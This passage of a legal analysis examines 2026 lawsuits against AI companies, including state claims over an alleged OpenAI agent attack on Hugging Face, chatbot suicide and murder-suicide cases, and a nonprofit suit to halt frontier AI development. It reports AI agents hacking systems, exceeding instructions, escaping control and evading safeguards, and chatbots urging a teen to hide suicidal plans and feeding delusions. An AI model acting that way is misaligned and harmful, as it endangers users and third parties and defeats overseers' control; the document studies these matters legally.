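Without waiting for new reporting rules, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the hack on 4 August. In the letter, issued by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated testing environment was isolated. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) followed with a subpoena three weeks later. Neither Iowa nor Alabama supervises OpenAI as a charity.

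Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served his own subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He also claims that the lack of safeguards led to the attack on Hugging Face, CalMatters reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

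In the 2025 memorandum, Bonta agreed only that he would not object to the restructuring, and he reserved the state's rights in any other litigation. He can therefore sue over OpenAI's conduct without proving that the company broke the memorandum's terms, although the same facts might also show that the safety committee had failed.

California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance and of making deceptive claims about safety, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares. Officials have brought such claims against polluters and, in California, against companies that promoted lead paint. A court can order the defendant to end the danger or pay to remove it. The deception claim looks easier to prove, because a judge can compare what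 OpenAI told the public about its safeguards with what it did. For the nuisance claim, Bonta will probably have to show that the danger extended beyond the one company that the agents attacked.

Neither theory depends on OpenAI's origins as a charity, so if Bonta wins, he or another attorney general could bring a similar case against Anthropic, Google or xAI.

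## Lawsuits over deaths and injuries linked to chatbots

Tort law, the law on compensation for injuries, lets a parent whose child has died sue anyone who wrongfully caused the death. The parent does not have to be a charity's settlor or hold public office, and American courts handle such claims routinely. Families have been bringing them against companies that make chatbots since 2024. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed the court records as of 25 October 2026 and found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. But the suits have raised questions that nobody in *Musk v. Altman* had to answer about how companies design and test AI models.

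The families mostly rely on two kinds of claim, strict product liability and negligence. Under strict product liability, a company must pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was careful. The defect can be in the design or in a failure to warn. In a negligence claim, the families have to prove that the company did not take reasonable care. Either way, they must prove that the defect or carelessness caused the injury.

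### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, in October 2024, after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Garcia's allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). She had to assume they were true because the defendants had asked her to dismiss the case.

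Garcia alleged that Sewell started using the app in April 2023, when the company rated it suitable for children of 12, and became addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. He died in February 2024, moments after a character had asked him to "come home". (The order gives the year as 2025, which is after Garcia sued.)

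Garcia also sued Google and the founders of Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The two men had developed an earlier chatbot at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and founded the start-up. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's model and rehired them both.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. It protects the right to speak and the right to receive speech, and a court order to pay damages for speech can violate it. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media, which courts protect, without explaining what made them alike. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice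 Amy Coney Barrett, who wondered whether a person still makes an expressive choice when a company lets an AI model decide which posts to remove.

Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and they disagree about software. She held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The possible design defects she identified were the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to filter out indecent content.

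This distinction works well for age checks, which have nothing to do with what a character says, but less well for mannerisms. A character's stutter or typed "Uhm" is both a design choice and part of what the character expresses. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but a lawyer could describe almost any complaint about a chatbot's words that way.

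On the negligence claim, the judge held that the company owed Sewell a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that it could control. She rejected the idea that the company had custody of him, as a hospital has of a patient. She dismissed Garcia's claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress and let nearly all the other claims proceed.

The claims against Google survived partly because its own employees had studied the dangers of its chatbots. Conway thought their reports could help prove that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. This might discourage companies from investigating dangers, but negligence law partly offsets that, since a company can also be liable for dangers it should have discovered.

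In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle. Moen found that the agreement became part of a global settlement with many families. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, and Garcia permanently dismissed her case three days later. The settlement terms are not on the court's docket. The lawsuits may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but the company had also struggled to bring in revenue, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

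By then Character.AI had changed its app. It had made some safety updates by the time of Conway's ruling, Futurism reported, and in November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Garcia's suit was probably not the only reason, since other families and regulators were also pressing the company.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. Their amended complaint, Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, sets out their allegations most fully.

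Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and gradually began to confide in it. The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, encouraged him to hide his intentions from his family, and offered to draft a note. OpenAI's moderation software, which scans messages for harmful content, allegedly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. OpenAI never ended a conversation or alerted his parents. The software gave the last photograph he sent, which showed his preparations, a risk score of zero.

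The family's lawyers blame changes in OpenAI's written instructions for how its models should behave. They quote three versions:

| Date | Instruction on self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, suggest support and crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | Treat it as a matter for "extra care" and no longer list it as disallowed content, but still do not encourage or enable it |

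The lawyers describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, which goes further than the words they quote. Someone who says he is in despair is not asking for content that promotes self-harm. Their comparison with copyright is more persuasive, because ChatGPT refused to reproduce song lyrics or whole books, so OpenAI evidently knew how to make it refuse. Still, refusing may not be the best way to respond to a suicidal teenager. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT immediately tell such users that it is not human and direct them to someone who can help.

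The Raines also criticise OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. OpenAI released the model on 13 May 2024, a day before Google was due to present a competing one. The complaint alleges that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google, cut months of planned safety tests to one week, and overruled staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behaviour.

The lawyers' best evidence on testing comes from OpenAI's report on its next major model, GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on tests that asked a single harmful question about instructions for self-harm. It scored 73.5 percent on tests with several exchanges in the same conversation, which are closer to how people use ChatGPT. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on single questions before it launched GPT-4o. The scores do not prove that, and the longer tests may also have been harder in other ways. But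 on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become "less reliable in long interactions".

Some of the other evidence would be harder to use at trial. The lawyers cite press reports about the rushed launch, and they cite Jan Leike's public criticism of OpenAI, probably the same posts that Judge Gonzalez Rogers excluded from Musk's trial as hearsay. The Raines would need Leike's testimony or OpenAI's internal records.

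The evidence that Altman had misdescribed a safety review mattered in Musk's case mainly because it suggested that he was dishonest, whereas the quality of the review is part of what the court has to judge in the Raines' case. To decide whether OpenAI was negligent, jurors would have to ask what a careful developer would have tested, for how long, and what it would have done about the results.

The strict liability claim also concerns OpenAI's design choices. California treats a design as defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under a 1978 California Supreme Court decision, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Stuart Russell wanted AI companies to be required to show that their systems are safe. This rule comes fairly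 close to that, but it applies only after an injury.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, including getting around its safeguards and using it without his parents' consent, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also disputes that ChatGPT is a product. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), it calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, which would take it outside strict liability. The argument is a serious one. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, explains that courts have usually seen software as a service. But the argument would not defeat the negligence claims, which do not require a product.

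The misuse defence seems weaker where it relies on Adam's age. OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT, and the Raines argue that it should have designed the model with such users in mind.

After the suit, OpenAI introduced parental controls and set up a council of advisers on well-being. The Raines call these changes cosmetic, because parents have to find the controls and switch them on, and because none of the council's eight members is an expert in suicide prevention. They also say the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide, though OpenAI had announced alerts for signs of acute distress. In October 2025 Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health and could now relax most of those restrictions.

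The Raines want a court order as well as money, partly because a company can reverse a voluntary change. They asked for mandatory age verification, parental consent for minors, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Such an order would directly change how ChatGPT treats its users, unlike any of the remedies Musk proposed.

The case has moved slowly since. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped it with about a dozen others so that one court could handle the evidence and legal questions they share. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while other reports count 12. By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In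 August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). No court seems to have decided yet whether ChatGPT is a product or whether OpenAI was negligent.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in a California state court that December. The bank alleges that ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's belief that his mother was spying on him and convinced him that he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

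Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI in federal court a few weeks later. The estate alleges, in a complaint quoted by Courthouse News, that ChatGPT told Soelberg he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. OpenAI asked to pause the federal case while the state cases went ahead, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 because he doubted that the state court would resolve everything. According to Daily Journal (2026), the state case is mainly about the killing and the federal one about the suicide. The state court grouped the bank's suit with the Raines', and neither judge has decided whether OpenAI was responsible.

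Adams's estate has one advantage over the Raines, because OpenAI cannot accuse her of misusing ChatGPT if she was not the one using it. Product liability can also protect bystanders. If defective brakes cause a car to hit a pedestrian, the pedestrian has a claim even though someone else bought the car.

The obstacle is that another person chose to kill her. Conway's order in Florida cites several older cases that blamed entertainment for violence. A mother sued over a video game that she said had inspired a player to stab her son, and other plaintiffs said that films, games and websites had led a consumer to kill. Their product liability claims failed because the alleged harm came from ideas. OpenAI could argue that any harm from Soelberg's conversations also came from ideas.

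The estate can reasonably answer that a game contains much the same material for every player, and its designers do not know who is playing. ChatGPT allegedly responded to Soelberg's own delusions about his mother over many conversations. If the logs confirm this, the comparison with a video game is rather weak. A failure-to-warn claim would be harder to make, because Soelberg might not have believed a warning on his screen and his mother might not have seen it.

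### The case for and against liability

Free speech advocates object to the Garcia ruling on principle. The campaign group FIRE, in its account of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's analysis "cursory" and says the First Amendment has blocked similar claims against other media for decades. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also argued in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that she was wrong. Conway's own order partly supports them. She quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment refers to "speech", not to speakers, and accepted that users have a right to receive it. If so, it is not obvious why protection should depend on whether a person chose the words, since a reader can learn from a chatbot's explanation of a political theory even if nobody intended it.

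In practice, they worry that companies would respond to liability by restricting what everyone can discuss. A chatbot that stops responding whenever someone mentions suicide would be useless to a novelist writing about it and perhaps harmful to a grieving user. Cheddar reported that Character.AI's lawyers warned of a "chilling effect" on the whole industry. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman wrote that either early rulings like Conway's could give plaintiffs false hope or the plaintiffs' lawyers could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

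The plaintiffs reply that they are suing over a product, not an opinion. *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), by Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, described the model itself as defective and the harm to young people as foreseeable. On this view, a company that profits from imitating a friend or therapist should pay when the imitation foreseeably injures someone, because otherwise families bear the losses from decisions that only the company could have made differently. A carmaker pays for faulty brakes on the same principle.

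Both sides have a point, and which is stronger depends on the defect alleged. A court could require age checks or reporting tools without judging any idea a chatbot expresses. The Raines mainly object to what ChatGPT wrote and the instructions behind it, so they face a harder free speech problem than Garcia did on age checks. But ordinary free speech law developed around authors who address the public, and it is a poor fit for software that talks privately with one child for hours a day.

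OpenAI may also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. That defence looks weak, because OpenAI's own model generates ChatGPT's replies. Social media companies have a better claim to that protection, since their users write the posts. Even so, verdicts in New Mexico and California in March 2026 held prominent platforms liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Jurors may well be as willing to hold a chatbot company liable, though an appeals court could still rule that the law does not allow it.

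### Causation, settlements and timing

The University of Minnesota article predicted that the negligence and wrongful death claims would depend on causation. The Raines have to show that the defects were a substantial factor in Adam's death. They point out that his use of ChatGPT rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 in April, after OpenAI had changed its instructions, while his messages about self-harm increased tenfold. But he could have used ChatGPT more because he was getting worse. The Raines' complaint quotes him saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Soelberg's estate similarly concedes that he was "more than ready to believe" in a delusional world.

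Statistics about users in general cannot establish whether ChatGPT contributed to a particular death. Altman estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT and still killed themselves. With so many users, some would die by suicide even if ChatGPT never harmed anyone, and the estimate does not measure how many of the deaths ChatGPT contributed to or how many others it helped prevent. Chat logs are better evidence. They can give lawyers a near-complete record of what someone read and wrote in his last weeks, which lawyers seldom have, and a jury could compare each reply with what he did next.

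A settlement can compensate a family sooner and spare them a trial, but it leaves the legal questions open. Because Garcia settled, no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and other judges do not have to follow it. The public also did not learn what Character Technologies and Google knew, whereas Musk's lawyers put their documents in evidence before he lost his case.

State attorneys general may be able to avoid part of the causation problem, because a state can generally seek penalties for deceptive claims about a product's safety without proving that the product killed a particular person. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law in June 2026 and that eight more states announced suits on 14 October. That same week, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private suits, one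 over the death of a 15-year-old.

All of these cases concern harm that has already happened. A verdict for the Raines would be about a model that OpenAI released in May 2024, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time they sued. The threat of damages can still make a company more careful with its next model, but only about injuries it expects someone could prove, and only if it will still have the money to pay.

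A court can sometimes act sooner. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI under the name Jane Doe, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him write fake clinical reports portraying her as dangerous. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes a claim of negligent entrustment, which usually covers people who lend a car or a gun to someone they should know is dangerous.

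The man had recently left a mental health facility, and she feared that he would use ChatGPT to plan violence. Four days after she sued, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May, Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before the suit, so the order changed little for the company. Kahn had evidence that the harassment of an identified woman had already begun, and he could rule on one man's account without deciding whether ChatGPT was defective.

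## What a trial on catastrophic AI risk would need

Judge Gonzalez Rogers had said that a federal court might one day hold a trial on the dangers of AI. On 12 November 2026, six months after Musk lost, four nonprofits asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX from developing more powerful AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits argue in their complaint that no other industry is allowed to treat its own unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all".

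No judge seems to have ruled on the suit yet. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers doubt anyone can sue to prevent such a disaster. The plaintiffs would need the right to sue over a future injury, a legal duty that the companies are breaking, and evidence that experts can defend under cross-examination. They would also need to ask for an order that a judge could enforce.

### An injury that has not happened yet

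The US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes. To have standing to sue, a plaintiff must have a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. A future injury can qualify if it is likely enough, but the Supreme Court can be demanding about how likely it must be. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), Amnesty and several lawyers and journalists challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications, because they feared it would pick up their own conversations with people abroad. The justices held, by five votes to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs were guessing that the government would target their contacts, use this particular law, get a surveillance court's approval, succeed in intercepting the communications and catch the plaintiffs' own words. Some had spent money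 to avoid surveillance, but the majority said that people cannot create standing by spending money because of a fear.

In a footnote, the Court conceded that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead. A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, it listed substantial risk as an alternative test. It has not said what percentage counts as substantial.

An extinction case would resemble *Clapper* because the harm depends on a chain of events. A company has to build a much more capable system, the system has to become dangerous, the safeguards have to fail, and nobody can stop it in time. If each step had an even chance of following the one before, the chance of all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. Few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing, but a defence lawyer would still call a 6 percent risk of extinction speculative.

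Courts have let people sue over far smaller risks when the estimates were reliable. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Experts' estimates implied that two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members would get skin cancer as a result, a risk of roughly 1 in 200,000 for each member at the lower end. The same court has since been stricter. In 2008 it dismissed a challenge by the consumer group Public Citizen to a standard for tyre-pressure warnings. Public Citizen is now one of the four nonprofits suing the AI companies.

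Even the lower of the annual risk figures that OpenAI's lawyer attributed to Stuart Russell, 1 percent, is 2,000 times as high as 1 in 200,000, so the size of the alleged risk is not the main obstacle. A bigger obstacle is that nobody has a model for AI comparable to the one scientists had of how ozone loss leads to cancer.

*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is more encouraging for a plaintiff. The Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, and wrote that "the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real". But Massachusetts was already losing coastline to the sea, and the Court gave it extra leeway because it was a state.

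Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in the summer of 2026, could sue for its losses, but it would not automatically be entitled to a court order about future models. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom the police had choked could seek damages but not an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again. An AI company's customers and others online might have a better chance of getting such an order if the attacks kept happening.

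State courts do not have to follow these federal limits, which probably helps explain why the nonprofits sued in one. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter the practice it is suing over. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that one plaintiff, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, says it diverted resources from other work to address AI risks. If that is enough, the nonprofits can establish standing without proving that anyone is likely to die. The same argument would probably fail in federal court, because in 2024 the US Supreme Court held that a group opposed to the abortion pill could not establish standing by spending money to oppose it.

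States can also sue under their own consumer protection laws. A federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). A first trial on catastrophic risk is therefore more likely to take place in a state court than in the federal court Gonzalez Rogers imagined.

### Finding a law that the companies are breaking

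It is not illegal to do something merely because it is dangerous. The Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" and "unfair" business practices, and lawyers usually prove the first by pointing to a breach of some other law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint calls five practices unlawful:

- letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
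- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Hacking is the easiest of these to connect to existing law, although criminal hacking laws generally require that someone intended the hacking. No statute forbids a company from developing AGI. The nonprofits therefore rely mainly on public nuisance, the theory that California's attorney general is also using against OpenAI. They cite both past incidents and possible future harm.

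Courts have occasionally stopped a nuisance before anyone was hurt. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a hazardous-waste site and remove the waste, after experts testified that the chemicals could leak or explode. The majority required a high probability of harm. Justice Howard Ryan, concurring, argued that a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is severe. His approach would suit an AI case well, but other courts do not have to adopt it. The case also differs from one about AI because a landfill threatens a particular village in ways that chemists and geologists understand.

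The companies can answer that California has already chosen how to regulate catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans but does not require them to stop development. Under a 1999 California Supreme Court decision, judges may not use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid what the legislature has permitted. This defence looks incomplete, because requiring a safety plan does not mean approving whatever a company does under it. Still, a judge might be reluctant to read a ban on AGI into a general law against unfair business practices when legislators considered the subject and did not write one.

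### Evidence from the companies themselves

In Musk's case, Russell could not give the jury other people's estimates of extinction risk. The nonprofits can partly avoid this problem by using their opponents' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the risk of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and Mark Zuckerberg's concern about keeping control of superintelligence.

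Some of these statements are stronger evidence than others. A court could use Amodei's number against Anthropic, but he could testify that it was a guess, and "really, really badly" could describe many outcomes besides extinction. OpenAI could deny that Sam Altman was speaking for it when he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, because he said so in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded the company. Anthropic's filing for its sale of shares is more persuasive, since a company can be sued for misleading investors. Anthropic warned there that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But companies also list remote dangers in these documents to protect themselves, so the warning does not show how likely Anthropic thought such an incident was.

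The complaint also relies on actual events. Besides the Hugging Face attack, it alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The companies' logs could help prove or disprove each allegation. They would also show how often agents exceed their instructions and whether monitoring catches them. Such evidence is much easier to defend in court than a probability of extinction.

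The nonprofits would still have to connect the incidents to a catastrophe. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds their evidence of control problems increasingly persuasive but thinks they tend to treat incomplete understanding as a lack of control. He points out that nobody can fully predict the behaviour of aircraft, medicines or financial markets either, and that society permits them because people can monitor and limit the risks. This is a fair criticism of the complaint's logic, but it is less reassuring about AI because the companies' controls failed in the incidents the nonprofits describe.

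An expert could help most by telling the court how often a model evaded its safeguards in tests, what the developer knew, and what precautions other dangerous industries would take with the same results, rather than by estimating the chance that everyone dies. A judge could check each of those opinions under the rule that excluded Russell's fourth opinion.

### What the judge would order

EconoTimes reports a request to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best as of 12 November 2026. It also reports a request to stop them from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones without human control.

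A court order has to state clearly what the defendant may not do, because disobeying it is contempt of court. "More capable" isn't clear enough. A new model might write better code but give worse medical advice, and an old one may become far more useful when a company connects it to new tools. A judge could limit the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. The second request is a little more practical because auditors could check who sets a research project's goals and who approves its results. But engineers already use AI for much of their work, so a court would have to decide whether a person is directing the research or just approving it.

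Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked in September for a temporary order that would be easier to supervise. It would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). An outside body could do the testing, and the judge would mainly have to check that this body was independent and that OpenAI had obeyed it. Uthmeier argued that OpenAI cannot regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. This makes an order look less urgent, but the company remains free to resume training when it likes.

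Eight other states have asked courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Read literally, such an order would nearly ban their development, since nobody currently knows how to guarantee alignment.

Companies that agreed among themselves to pause could face antitrust suits. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The users call the agreement an illegal restraint on competition. A court order binding the same companies would probably give them a good defence to such claims, but it would not bind a laboratory in China or an American company that was not a defendant.

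### What climate cases can and cannot teach

Climate litigation is the best test of how courts handle a danger that affects everyone and builds up over years. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut*, several states, New York City and three land trusts sued five large producers of carbon dioxide. They called the emissions a public nuisance and asked a judge to cap them and lower the cap every year for at least a decade. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against them because Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency authority over those emissions. It did not matter whether the agency had used that authority. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg added that judges lack an agency's scientific and economic resources and cannot commission studies or consult the public.

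The main reason for that decision does not apply to AI. Congress has not given any agency general authority over frontier models, so no statute has displaced judge-made federal law in this area. If Congress created a regulator, AI companies could use the 2011 decision to argue that federal nuisance suits must end, even if the regulator did very little. Claims under state law might still survive.

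*Juliana v. United States* is more troubling for anyone who wants a trial in Oakland, because it comes from the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the federal courts there. Twenty-one young people claimed that the government's support for fossil fuels violated their constitutional rights. In January 2020 two of the three judges accepted that climate change was injuring some of them and that government policy contributed to it, but dismissed the case because a remedy would require a judge to spend many years supervising a national plan to cut emissions. The third judge, Josephine Staton, compared the government to one that sees an asteroid coming and shuts down its only defences. The young people tried to revive the case with a narrower request, but it ended in March 2025 when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

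Plaintiffs suing five AI companies would be asking for less than the Juliana plaintiffs, who sought a new national energy system. It is also easier to say who is causing the danger and whom an order should bind, because a handful of developers train the most powerful models, while almost everyone on Earth contributes to carbon emissions. But the Juliana plaintiffs had an advantage that AI plaintiffs lack, because climate change had already damaged their homes and health, and the government's own scientists largely agreed about the cause.

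The Dutch courts took a different view of their role. In 2013, the environmental foundation Urgenda and almost 900 citizens sued the Netherlands for doing too little about emissions. A court in The Hague ordered the state to cut emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019. The Supreme Court relied on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which require a state to act against a real and immediate risk even if the harm will take decades to occur. The judges set the minimum cut and let the government decide how to achieve it. The country narrowly met the target, partly because the pandemic reduced emissions.

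That division of labour could carry over to AI. A court might require independent testing to a stated standard and leave engineers to work out how to meet it. But the Dutch judges took the 25 percent figure from a range for rich countries in international scientific reports, which the Dutch state had accepted. AI has no agreed unit of measurement comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide, and no accepted target. A US version of *Urgenda* would also have to rely on law other than the Constitution, which generally limits what government may do to people and seldom requires it to protect them from private companies.

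A later Dutch case against the oil company Shell is closer to a suit against AI companies. In 2021 a trial court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45 percent by 2030. An appeals court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which a single company should cut them. A court hearing a suit against an AI company could easily do the same, accepting that the company has a duty but finding itself unable to say how much safety that duty requires.

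### Are judges able to decide this?

Ginsburg's objection is partly that judges may know too little to decide the question. A judge hears what two sets of lawyers choose to present and may have no background in computer science. By the time the judge has ruled and the appeals are over, the models in the evidence could be several generations old. The objection is also that judges lack a mandate to make this decision. Claims Journal reports that the Trump administration has so far avoided large-scale regulation because it fears losing ground to China. A judge in San Francisco who halted the five companies would be overriding that choice without having to answer to voters, and probably without hearing much evidence about China.

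On the other side, generalist judges routinely settle technical disputes, such as whether a drug caused an illness or whether one chip design copies another. Federal judges can appoint their own experts, and after the government's antitrust case against Microsoft, a committee of software specialists helped monitor the company's compliance. Gonzalez Rogers has supervised a technology company herself. In 2021 she ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple responded with a new commission on those payments, and in 2025 she found that it had wilfully violated her order.

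The Apple case supports both views. It shows that a judge can detect a sham by reading a company's internal documents, but doing so took more than three years, and only money was at stake. If a court took that long to discover that an AI developer had evaded a safety order, it might have no useful remedy left.

The argument about expertise was strongest in 2011 because an expert agency existed and could act. If no agency has that power, a judge who declines to decide leaves the question to the companies. This is a good reason for courts to hear claims about specific failures, such as agents that escaped or tests that a company promised and did not run. It is a weaker reason for a judge to limit how capable any AI may be, because neither the law nor the science gives her a standard for setting that limit.

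### The Stop AI trial

Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on AI development, has already tried to put extinction risk before a jury as a defence to criminal charges. On 22 February 2025 members of the group chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of it. The police told them they could continue on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026). Wynd Kaufmyn, a former college teacher, was the first of them to stand trial in the city.

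Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Mishaan subpoenaed Altman to testify about the risks, but the court quashed the subpoena in December 2025, as Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported. In California, a defendant who claims necessity must prove on the balance of probabilities that she faced an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative, did not create a greater danger than the one she was preventing, and reasonably believed that her act was necessary.

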